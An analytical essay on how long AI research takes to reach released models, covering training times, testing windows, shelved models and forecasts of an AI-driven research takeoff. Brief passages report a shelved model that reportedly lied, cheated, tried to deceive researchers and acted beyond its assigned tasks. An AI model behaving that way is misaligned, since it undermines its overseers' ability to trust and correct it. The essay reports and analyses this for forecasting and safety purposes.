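| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 64 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 days |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 180 days |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 89 days |
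| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 90 days |

In an analysis of 38 large language models, Epoch AI found that training times at the frontier had grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020. If that trend has continued, a frontier run now takes a little over seven months.

Three months seems a better guess. Grok 3 trained for slightly less time than GPT-4 while using about 17 times as much compute, whereas the trend would have almost doubled the training time. Developers can finish a bigger run in the same time by using more or faster chips, and a lab in a close race has good reason to do so. But the newest training time in the table is almost two years old, and a lab with fewer chips than it wants may accept a longer run.

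There is also a point beyond which a longer run is a waste. A run mostly uses the software and chips that were available when it began, so a lab that starts later has less time to train but better tools. In a simple model of this trade-off, the longest run worth doing depends on how fast the tools improve. Epoch AI estimates that software gets 3x better a year and chips 1.35x better for the same price, which gives:

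longest worthwhile run = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Given the uncertainty in those growth rates, the answer ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI notes that a developer can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, so the model doesn't fit perfectly.

The formula also implies that research automation would shorten the longest worthwhile run. If software improved at twice the usual pace, the limit would fall to 4.8 months:

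1 / (2 × ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.40 years

A lab in that position would want shorter training runs on more chips, because a model that trained for eight months would be badly out of date when it was finished.

### From pretraining to release

Companies often announce a model publicly weeks or months after training ends, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview contains some of the best-documented dates. The model looked so capable during training that Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely. Staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and offered it to a small group of partners.

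Anthropic probably continued post-training after February 24, alongside testing, because it gave staff an early version and ran most of the published evaluations on the final one. The six weeks are therefore the time from a usable model to a restricted release, and they don't show how long post-training took in total.

GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap, of at least six weeks. OpenAI's data include reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by July 20, and the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI twice restricted work on those models that summer.

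Safety testing by outsiders takes up less of this period than it once did. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to gather what labs and testers have disclosed, and spot-checked the results.

| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI began recruiting testers about 7 months before |
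| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Testers had versions from about 2.5 months before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR got access 4 weeks before and tested for 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | The UK AI Security Institute tested for 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | The same institute had 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested for 8 days |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some give the first contact with testers and others the length of one group's work, but the recent testing windows are short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to develop would have taken too long. Outside testers can't easily insist on more time because they depend on companies to give them access voluntarily. One tester said in Axios' *The people testing AI for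 danger can't keep up* (2026) that "you have to stay on their good side."

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of these evaluations. Moving from three business days to 20 would add about three and a half weeks to the lag if the lab did nothing else in the meantime. In practice it would add less, because testers can start on an unfinished version while post-training continues, though they may then miss problems that appear only in the final model.

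A public release also requires work largely unrelated to the research. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) lists classifiers that block dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure deployment through cloud companies, and legal and communications work. Labs also train models further for tasks such as designing slides, which their own researchers hardly need. A lab that only wanted a better research assistant could skip nearly all of this.

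### Quicker routes to customers

Changes to the software around a model can reach customers within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that detected attempts to use it for building competing frontier models. By June 11 the company had changed what happened when these classifiers were triggered, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This change to a safeguard did not make the model smarter, but a lab could update an agent's tools or instructions in much the same way.

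Research that makes a model cheaper to serve can also be deployed quickly. Once engineers have checked that a faster kernel gives correct results, they can use it to run the existing model. The lab might pass on the savings within weeks through lower prices or higher usage limits, or it might keep them, in which case customers would notice nothing.

A post-training improvement usually takes longer, because the lab has to train the model further and test it again, but it can skip pretraining. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar reports that the newer model was supposed to be much better at doing tasks without human help. A gap of one or two months leaves little time for a full pretraining run, so GPT-6.1 Astra was more likely the same network with more post-training, or a model whose pretraining had begun much earlier.

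The *retraining delay* is the part of the lag that comes from having to train a new model. It is zero for a better kernel, perhaps a month or two for a post-training method, and at least several months for a new architecture. An automated lab that found all three on the same day would release them months apart.

### Frequent releases from slow projects

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, Mythos Preview to partners on April 7, and Fable 5 on June 9. These releases were 73, 61 and 63 days apart, less than the roughly 90 days that pretraining alone seems to take. Either some of the models didn't need new pretraining or Anthropic was working on several at once, and probably both are true.

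The development of Mythos Preview must have overlapped with that of Opus 4.6, because staff were using Mythos Preview 19 days after Opus 4.6 came out, far too short a time to pretrain it. If pretraining took 90 days and staff got access as soon as it ended, it began around November 26, two days after the release of Opus 4.5. Any post-training before staff got access would mean an earlier start. An architecture idea from December would therefore have been too late for Mythos Preview, even though the public first heard of the model in April.

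The number of models a lab has in progress follows from the length of a project and the time between releases:

models in progress = time per model / time between releases

If a lab releases a model every ten weeks, and each model takes 30 weeks from the final choice of design to release, the lab has three in progress at a time. Customers get a new model every ten weeks, but its design is at least 30 weeks old when it is released.

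A lab gains from overlapping projects mainly because the stages of development need different resources. Pretraining uses many chips for months but needs few people to monitor it, while safety testing and launch preparation take a lot of staff time and relatively few chips, so staff can finish one model while another is in pretraining. Two pretraining runs that each get half a cluster take about twice as long as they would with all of it.

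A lab can also spread the results of one round of research over several launches. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in September. Models in one family may well share much of their data and training methods, so three launches in a month could reflect roughly one round of research.

### Pauses, shelved models and restricted access

OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face break-in is one of the few delays with a published length. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments, then brought it back with heavy restrictions. Some work then resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused. On August 7, OpenAI added more restrictions after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

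The pause could have delayed GPT-6 Astra by more than two weeks, because teams also had to rebuild their workflows, or by less if testing and launch preparation continued. OpenAI still released the model within about ten weeks of the shutdown, so even a serious security incident added weeks to the lag rather than several months.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Gangwar, the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given.

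A lab that shelves a model can still use the research behind it, either by post-training the same network again or by using the same methods in the next model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. If the useful improvements in GPT-6.1 carried over, customers got them about a month late. If the bad behaviour came from the same training that made GPT-6.1 more independent, OpenAI may have had to give up some of the improvement, and that part could take much longer to reach customers.

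Restricted access can make the lag different for each ability. Ordinary customers first got a model about as strong overall as Mythos Preview when Fable 5 came out, 105 days after Anthropic's staff got the Preview. But when Fable 5's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the Preview's hacking skills had still not reached the public in June. Requests flagged by the classifiers for frontier AI development also go to an Opus model. These classifiers are narrow and should not affect most AI research, but they cover tasks such as building pretraining pipelines, so customers can't fully use Fable 5 for some of the work that matters most to research automation.

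Some models may never be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and described arguments over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These sources are anonymous and may be more worried than their colleagues. But Mowshowitz reports other evidence of a gap between internal and public models. The estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rose from about 1.7x to 1.9x when its recent internal models were included along with its public ones.

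This delay isn't new. In 2025, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that this model was still months from release when GPT-5 launched that August.

Delaying pretraining holds back a lab's own researchers as well as its customers. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. If a lab instead finishes a model and keeps it internal, the release lag grows, but its researchers can use the model to build the next one.

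Patel expects labs to hold models back for longer as research speeds up, because preparing a release takes effort away from research and a leading lab may have more to gain from its next model than from selling the current one. Even if the delay stayed the same, faster research would widen the gap in ability between a lab's internal and released models. At Anthropic's earlier pace, 105 days of progress added about 4.4 points on its capabilities index, compared with about 8.3 at the pace METR found for the past year. But labs also have reasons to keep releasing their best models, since revenue pays for chips and a lab that stopped selling them would give competitors an opening.

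Amodei has proposed a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a newly trained model to develop a more capable one. This would slow the research without directly delaying a release. Patel would start the waiting period only when the lab releases the model to the public. If that period were 90 days and Fable 5 counted as the public release, Anthropic couldn't have used Mythos models for AI research until September 7, more than six months after its staff got access.

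Patel's rule would give labs a strong reason to release sooner, which is its purpose. *Beware delaying public deployment* also argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it. But a lab in a hurry to release might cut its safety testing, and the time given to some outside testers has already shrunk to a few days.

A shortage of chips can lengthen the lag at almost any stage. If only 75,000 of the planned 100,000 chips were available, the 90-day run would take 120 days. The larger tests would also have to wait for chips, and a finished model that was expensive to run might go to only a few customers at first. Outsiders could mistake these delays for caution about safety.

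### A worked calendar

The calendar below follows a hypothetical new architecture that first works in a small experiment on January 1, 2027. The training times come from the range in Epoch AI's data, which includes 64 days for PaLM, about 90 for several later models and 180 for Falcon-180B. The nine weeks of restricted access match the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The figures for larger tests, waiting and post-training are guesses.

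| Stage | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tests | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Wait for the next main run | 1 week | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Pretraining | 9 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Post-training | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Remaining safety tests and launch work | 1 week | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Restricted access | None | None | 9 weeks |
| **Total** | **16 weeks** | **35 weeks** | **81 weeks** |
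| **General release** | **April 23, 2027** | **September 3, 2027** | **July 21, 2028** |

The middle column allows nine weeks between pretraining and release. If staff got an early version after three weeks, six would remain before release, which is how long Mythos Preview took to reach its partners.

The short and long totals are both unlikely, because they require every stage to go quickly or every stage to go slowly. The long total is perhaps more likely than the short one, since a chip shortage or a more cautious safety policy could slow several stages at once.

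A post-training method that needed the same tests could skip both the wait for a main run and the pretraining itself. It would take 6, 14 or 35 weeks in total, and in the middle case customers would have it by April 9. It might still have to wait for the lab's next round of post-training.

If the lab shelved the middle-case model just before launch, customers would have to wait for a later model to get the new architecture. Main runs start every 16 weeks, so the next model would already be well under way and would probably use the same architecture. It would come out around December 24, 2027, almost a year after the first experiment.

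## How forecasters model the delay

A simple model of the release lag needs only two numbers. If a lab's effective compute doubles every *d* months, and a research result takes *G* months to reach a released model, then the released model trails the research by:

gap = 2^(*G* / *d*)

The exponent is the number of doublings that occur between a result and its release to customers. With a six-month lag and a doubling every eight months, the exponent is 0.75 and the gap is about 1.7x. If faster research shortens the doubling time to four months and the lag stays at six, the exponent rises to 1.5 and the gap to about 2.8x. Doubling the pace therefore squares the gap, and the lab would have to cut the lag to three months to keep the gap at 1.7x.

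A gap of 2.8x means that a model built with the lab's newest methods and chips would have 2.8 times as much effective compute as the released model. This doesn't make the released model about a third as good, and customers might not notice the difference in their work.

Six months is a reasonable estimate of the average lag. In the middle case of the previous section's calendar, an improvement that needs new pretraining takes 35 weeks to reach customers, and a post-training method takes 14. If each kind accounts for half of a lab's doublings, the average lag is 24.5 weeks, a little under six months.

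The formula also assumes a steady pace. Suppose effective compute doubled every eight months until three months ago and has doubled every four months since. A model released today with a six-month lag is 3/8 + 3/4 = 1.125 doublings behind, or 2.2x. The gap won't reach 2.8x, which the formula gives for a four-month doubling time, for another three months.

Forecasters have mostly modelled a different delay, the time a lab takes to train each new model. If AI does the research, each better model speeds up work on the next, but only once its own training is finished. Long training times therefore slow the research, regardless of what the lab releases.

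### The feedback loop without a delay

Better AI researchers find software improvements faster, and those improvements produce even better AI researchers. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson capture the balance between these two effects in one number, *r*, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it adds as much useful work as running twice as many copies of the old AI.

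Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so it takes two months. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same (*r* = 1).

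Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, assuming that AI does all the research and the lab adds no chips. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With *r* at 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and about a week. With *r* at 0.7, they take 41, 55 and 74 days. Progress slows in this second case, but it still brings a roughly 30-fold improvement in a little under a year after automation.

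Estimates of *r* lie on both sides of 1.

| Source | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | about 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2 |
| Chan, Winter and colleagues | central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 in three subfields of AI |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite higher figures, but in two of the three subfields the 90% interval extends below 1. Tom Davidson co-wrote all three papers, so their estimates aren't independent. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some of the apparent return to research may be due to that growth instead. An *r* somewhat above 1 is a reasonable guess, but the evidence doesn't justify much confidence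 in it.

None of these calculations includes a retraining delay. In them, the AI workforce grows as soon as software improves, which is about right for a faster kernel but wrong for a better pretraining method.

A calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues shows how much the length of training runs can matter. They assume full automation, with the efficiency of training software first doubling in 4.5 months and each later doubling taking 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast. But the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, less than a typical frontier training run, and the ninth takes about 15 days. In the formula, all later doublings take about seven weeks in total, so efficiency would become infinite before a three-month run started after the ninth doubling could finish. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that long training runs could constrain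 the loop and that there is no direct evidence of how much they would limit it.

### Spending software gains on shorter runs

Eth and Davidson answer that a lab doesn't have to use all its software gains to make models more capable. Suppose a training run takes two months and researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The lab could use a factor of three to cut the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to improve capability. If it makes each run somewhat shorter than the last, the loop can keep speeding up. They conclude that retraining would probably delay a runaway acceleration rather than prevent it.

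The length of the delay is the subject of Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that describes itself as rough. It asks how many times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Under the same assumption about researchers as before, the answer follows from *r*:

doublings needed = *r* / (*r* − 1)

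An *r* of 1.25 gives five doublings of efficiency, the note's central estimate. But to double the pace of the whole cycle, the lab also has to halve its training time. That takes one more doubling, so that the lab can train an equally capable model with half the compute.

| *r* | Doublings needed without retraining | With retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
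| 2 | 2 | 3 | 50% |

Retraining therefore slows a gradual acceleration slightly and an abrupt one a lot. In this analysis it can never stop an acceleration, because adding one to a finite number leaves it finite. That conclusion assumes labs can keep halving the training time. Forethought warns that the delay could be much longer if they can't spread training across enough chips at once to do this.

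Forethought also built two simple spreadsheet models. In both, a lab has just finished training an AI that can do all of the lab's research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025. One model applies each improvement immediately. In the other, the lab spends half its compute on research and half on continually training its AI.

New methods make each extra unit of training worth more, but they don't improve the training the AI has already had, so they take time to improve the model that does the research. After sixty days, a unit of training is worth four times as much as at the start, but the AI has accumulated only 1.6 times as much effective training.

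The table gives the months until capability goes to infinity in the spreadsheets. In reality, growth would run into some limit before then.

| Doublings needed without retraining | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the process take two to three and a half times as long, a far larger increase than the 20% in the first analysis. Much of the increase comes from training taking compute away from research, rather than from waiting for training to finish. The model without retraining puts all the compute into research, and halving that compute would double every figure in its column. With a 30-day first run, that doubling accounts for nearly the whole delay in the first two rows. With a 100-day first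 run, the slow build-up of training adds a further 60% to 80%.

Most of the remaining disagreement comes from different starting points. The spreadsheets begin with research already moving very fast and, in the last column, training runs as long as today's. The first analysis assumes that labs gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short when AI takes over the research completely. Forethought therefore thinks an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless runs have shrunk to a month or less by then, or labs find large gains that need no retraining.

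The gradual version looks more plausible, since AI is taking over the research in stages and labs have time to adjust. But there is no public evidence that frontier training runs have started to get shorter. In Epoch AI's data, they get longer from 2020, or at best level off at around three months. Both of Forethought's approaches also leave out some ways to avoid the wait, such as post-training an existing model.

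### When runs can't get any shorter

Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the standard equations hide the importance of the delay. They treat improvement as continuous, while AI research improves its own tools in steps. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this improvement the *generation time*.

If every generation takes at least some fixed time, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the steps become. Capability can reach infinity in a finite time, as it does in Forethought's spreadsheets, only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time.

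The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example of such shrinking in 1985. In his example, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years.

Now suppose that no generation can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or just under four years in total. After that, speed doubles once a month, so computers get about 4,000 times faster in the following year. The minimum generation time keeps speed from becoming infinite, but it doesn't necessarily make progress slow. Ord makes a similar point about safety, noting that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

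Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum in practice, and notes that Eth and Davidson don't claim training runs could keep getting shorter forever. Some loops already take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions and tools, but the agent would probably soon run out of useful changes unless the underlying model also changed. Designing better pretraining takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

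For forecasts of the next few years, whether growth reaches infinity matters less than the minimum time each generation takes. In the spreadsheet case that reaches infinity after eight months without retraining, the formula for *r* implies that software would be about a thousand times better after a little over six months, when it would be doubling roughly once a week. A one-week minimum would change only the growth after that point, while a three-month minimum would change nearly all of it.

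It is therefore worth knowing where the floor lies, but outsiders mostly don't know. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Forecasters could then use those figures in place of one of the larger guesses in their models.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive and also simulates the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from automating research to far surpassing people. In the December 2025 version, the fastest takeoffs usually came from improvements in research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments. An AI with better taste finds better software, which improves its taste further. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling takes less time than the last, even without more chips.

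That version applied each software gain immediately, so a simulated lab could go through repeated doublings without stopping to train a model. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project found a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. Lifland's own estimate was slightly higher, at 30%, partly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and production.

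In August 2026 the forecasters began to simulate the training run of the leading lab's best model. In the simulation, a better algorithm now raises that model's abilities only through training. Lifland and colleagues describe the result as a "somewhat slower takeoff", with a lower chance of a very fast one. Forethought's first analysis also found an effect that was modest overall and concentrated in the extreme cases.

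Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a six-month minimum on the time from an Automated Coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, in a randomly chosen quarter of the simulations. The real research process has many more steps than the model, and Halstead worried that some of them can't be rushed. The team had overlooked the retraining step, for example, until recently.

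By itself, this lowers the chance of a takeoff shorter than six months by exactly a quarter, for example from 20% to 15%. The six months and the quarter are both judgement calls, but leaving out the minimum would have been a less plausible one. Halstead also capped the length of many takeoffs at two, five or ten years, to allow for faster chip production.

Simulating the training run also lets forecasters estimate how rules that limit a lab's computing power would affect progress. With less compute for training, a lab has to accept a longer run or a weaker model, which later affects any AI researcher that depends on the next model.

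The project's dates are still not release dates. The Superhuman AI Researcher that Lifland and colleagues now expect in 2027 is a model a lab could use internally. Its pretraining would already be over, so adding the full eight months from the previous section would count that training twice. The remaining delay would be closer to the six weeks Claude Mythos Preview took to go from Anthropic's staff to its first partners, or the 105 days before the public had a model of about the same overall strength.

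### Internal and public models in earlier forecasts

An influential earlier model barely dealt with such delays. In 2023, Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* divided the work of improving AI software and hardware into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute AI would need to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, the model converted research effort into software efficiency and multiplied this by training compute to get effective compute. In that calculation, a software gain raises effective compute as soon as researchers find it.

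That simplification was reasonable for Davidson's question. With the original settings, the model's date for artificial general intelligence was 2040, and a few months of retraining hardly matter to a forecast 17 years ahead. Retraining time matters much more when the forecast is for next year and the takeoff might last a few months.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional scenario rather than an equation, and it separates internal models from public ones from the start. While the fictional lab OpenBrain is selling Agent-0, it is already developing Agent-1, which is unusually good at AI research. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 at first. It develops Agent-3 in March 2027 and releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and less capable version, in July.

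The scenario also avoids the retraining delay, because OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day with new data and never really finishes training it. This resembles the continual training in Forethought's spreadsheet, where improvements reach the AI only gradually. Daily updating helps the story get from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. If OpenBrain had to train each model from scratch in 100 days, and needed each one to build the next, it could train fewer than four in that year.

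The four-month gap between Agent-3 and its smaller version is more a plot decision than an estimate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the takeoff forecast helped the team space out the main milestones but mostly served to explain their reasoning. The team made few changes to the story's dates because each would have required a lot of rewriting.

The separation still made the scenario easier to check, because the scenario gives one figure for how much public models speed up AI research and another for internal models. Lifland and colleagues had previously compared a single estimate with both figures, but when they compared the scenario with reality in August 2026, they estimated the two speedups separately. Testing the internal figure against a public model would make the scenario seem further ahead of reality than it was.

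### Testing and the choice to withhold a model

Forethought's cycle goes from better software to retraining and back to research, with no safety testing in between. The AI Futures Project's forecasts exclude deliberate slowdowns, so they leave out the case where a lab withholds a model because it is worried. *AI 2027* includes withholding as an event in its story, but gives no rule for when a lab would do it.

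Testing affects the loop only if it comes before the lab's own researchers start using a model. Anthropic's first review of that kind, for Mythos Preview, took 24 hours. That adds about 1% to a 100-day training run, so leaving it out of a forecast causes little error today. If runs shrank to ten days, the same review would add 10%, and reviewers would probably want more time with a more capable AI.

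Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model in its research would matter much more. With 30-day training runs, even the shorter wait would stretch a generation to 90 days, allowing about four generations a year. The wait would be the kind of floor Ord describes. But if each generation had four times the effective compute of the last, effective compute would still grow 256-fold in a year. A lab could also keep improving the tools around an approved model during the wait, unless the rule covered those too.

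Public releases also face delays that the feedback loop doesn't, and these may not shrink as research speeds up. Suppose that preparing and training a model takes four months of a six-month lag, and that the lab shortens this part in step with the pace of research. The other two months, for safety tests, launch work and the decision to release, stay the same because they depend on people.

| Effective compute doubles every | Release lag | Gap | Gap if the lag stayed at six months |
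|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 2.8x | 2.8x |
| 2 months | 4 months | 4x | 8x |
| 1 month | 3 months | 8x | 64x |

Shorter training runs keep the gap much smaller than a fixed lag would. But the gap still grows, entirely because of the two months that the takeoff models leave out. In the last row, those two months account for two of the three doublings that customers are missing. At that pace, holding models back for another two months would widen the gap from 8x to 32x, even if training took no longer.

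## What automated research would look like in model releases

If AI did a large share of a lab's research and sped up its progress, the lab's released models should improve faster from year to year and gain more capability per unit of training compute. They should also arrive more often or in bigger steps, and pull ahead of models from labs with weaker internal AI. But all of these can happen without automation, and to identify the cause, an outsider usually needs a number the lab hasn't published.

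### Faster improvement and more efficient training

A change of pace takes time to show. On Anthropic's capabilities index, METR's comparison implies about 15.3 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. Suppose a lab releases one unusually good model, and outsiders want to know whether it was a one-off or the start of the faster trend. The two predictions for later models move apart by 1.14 points a month. If models typically land about two points above or below the trend, the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation of:

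2 × √2 = 2.8 points

The predictions differ by twice that much after about five months. Research gains also take just under six months, on average, to reach customers, so outsiders comparing two models would notice a change of pace about 11 months after it happened in the lab. Comparing more models would shorten the wait a little.

A steeper trend could also come from labs using more training compute for reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, estimates that time horizons have been growing about 10x a year, up from roughly 3x before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending and can't keep expanding so quickly. If horizons keep growing at the faster rate through 2027, reinforcement learning becomes a poor explanation. Labs could settle the question sooner by publishing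 how they divide each model's training compute.

Tuning to benchmarks can steepen the trend too. A tuned model should do worse on tasks written after its training than its scores on older public tests would predict.

More capability per unit of training compute is a more direct sign of better software. Chan and colleagues expect large, sustained gains in compute efficiency if automation produces better algorithms and data faster. But outsiders rarely know how much compute was used to train a model. If software normally improves 3x a year, doubling the pace would make that 9x a year. Someone who underestimated a model's training compute by a factor of three would see the same apparent gain without any speed-up.

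Errors that large are easy to make. Todd notes that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times the size. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training data, so Mythos Preview would have needed five times the compute if it was trained on the same amount of data, and 25 times if it was trained on five times as much. That fivefold uncertainty is bigger than a normal year of software progress, even if price is a good guide to size.

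A lab can train a small model partly on the output of a larger one, which makes the small model look very efficient unless the calculation includes some of the larger model's compute.

### Release frequency and the lead between labs

The number of launches is a poor measure of progress without the size of each improvement. A lab that gains 15.3 points a year and releases a model every four months improves by 5.1 points per release. If its pace almost doubles to 29 points a year and it releases a model every two months, each release improves by only 4.8 points. Since a lab can also split one round of research into several launches, outsiders need to know when pretraining began and which models share the same pretrained network.

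Automation could also widen the lead of the lab with the best internal models. If that lab gained 29 points in a year and its rival gained 15.3, the gap would grow by almost 14 points. But a lead can grow for other reasons. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's 2024 speed-up put its models at the industry's frontier for a while, until Anthropic's own speed-up let it take the lead.

A year-long lead could simply mean that one lab adopted a training method first. A lead that kept growing after rivals had adopted the same method would be stronger evidence of automation. The absence of a lead would be weak evidence either way, because several labs could automate at the same rate, and ideas spread when researchers change jobs. A fair comparison would need scores for several labs' internal models on the same benchmarks at the same dates.

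### The Mythos Preview jump

Mythos Preview is a good test case because people tried to explain its scores months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Todd estimated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index, in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's system card for the model shows how easily such estimates change. If the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86x. If it began with Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28x. Moving the break by one model more than doubled the estimated speed-up because the estimate depended so heavily on the last data point.

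Todd considered four explanations. Mythos Preview might have been a fluke, especially since Anthropic had been behind on the index and may just have caught up. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an amount it couldn't keep repeating. Models might have been learning general skills for long tasks, which would make scores on those tasks rise ever faster. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two most plausible.

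The timing counts heavily against the last explanation. Mythos Preview could not have helped with its own early development, so the relevant uplift is that of older models. Anthropic's researchers put their median uplift from Opus 4.6 at 2x, and even that model came out only 19 days before staff got Mythos Preview. Taking 2x at face value, with Greenblatt's exponent and software at 0.6 of normal progress, gives:

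2^0.55 = 1.46

0.6 × 1.46 + 0.4 = 1.28

That would turn two months of work into about two and a half months of progress, well short of six. Anthropic also interviewed the people responsible and said it could confidently credit the gains it had identified to human research. The company had some reason to play down AI's role, since a large role would have brought it closer to a threshold in its safety policy, but the arithmetic supports the same conclusion.

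Claude Opus 4.7 is further evidence that the jump came mainly from a larger model. It came out nine days after Mythos Preview and landed on the old trend. dprkay argues that if better research methods explained the jump, Anthropic must have used unusually little training compute on Opus 4.7, which cancelled out the gains from those methods. The larger-model explanation can be consistent with METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because Mythos Preview may have been on the long-run compute trend while the Opus models released around it were below it.

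Analysts outside Anthropic converted its scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend, which had already steepened in 2024. Anthropic's index put the model far above the company's own earlier trend. Together, these results are consistent with Anthropic catching up to the industry. A commenter on Todd's article explained that both charts used the same Anthropic scores, so the conversion isn't an independent check on them.

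METR's time horizons provided a more independent test. Todd expected an 80% horizon of around six hours if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes, about half the prediction but twice the previous record of 1.5 hours. At one doubling every four months, that was four months of progress, so the jump was probably real but smaller than it first looked.

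### What the unreleased models add

The released models alone could be explained by Anthropic moving up to a larger model once and then improving at its old pace. Mowshowitz was always sceptical of this explanation but calls it a valid reading of the public data. He thinks the internal models make it untenable because they kept improving too quickly.

Two of the internal models score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates, which dprkay converts to about three weeks of progress at the new pace. The estimated speed-up over METR's earlier trend rises from 1.7x to 1.9x, or from 26 to 29 points a year, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The internal models are useful mainly because they add data points after the jump, where the two stories differ.

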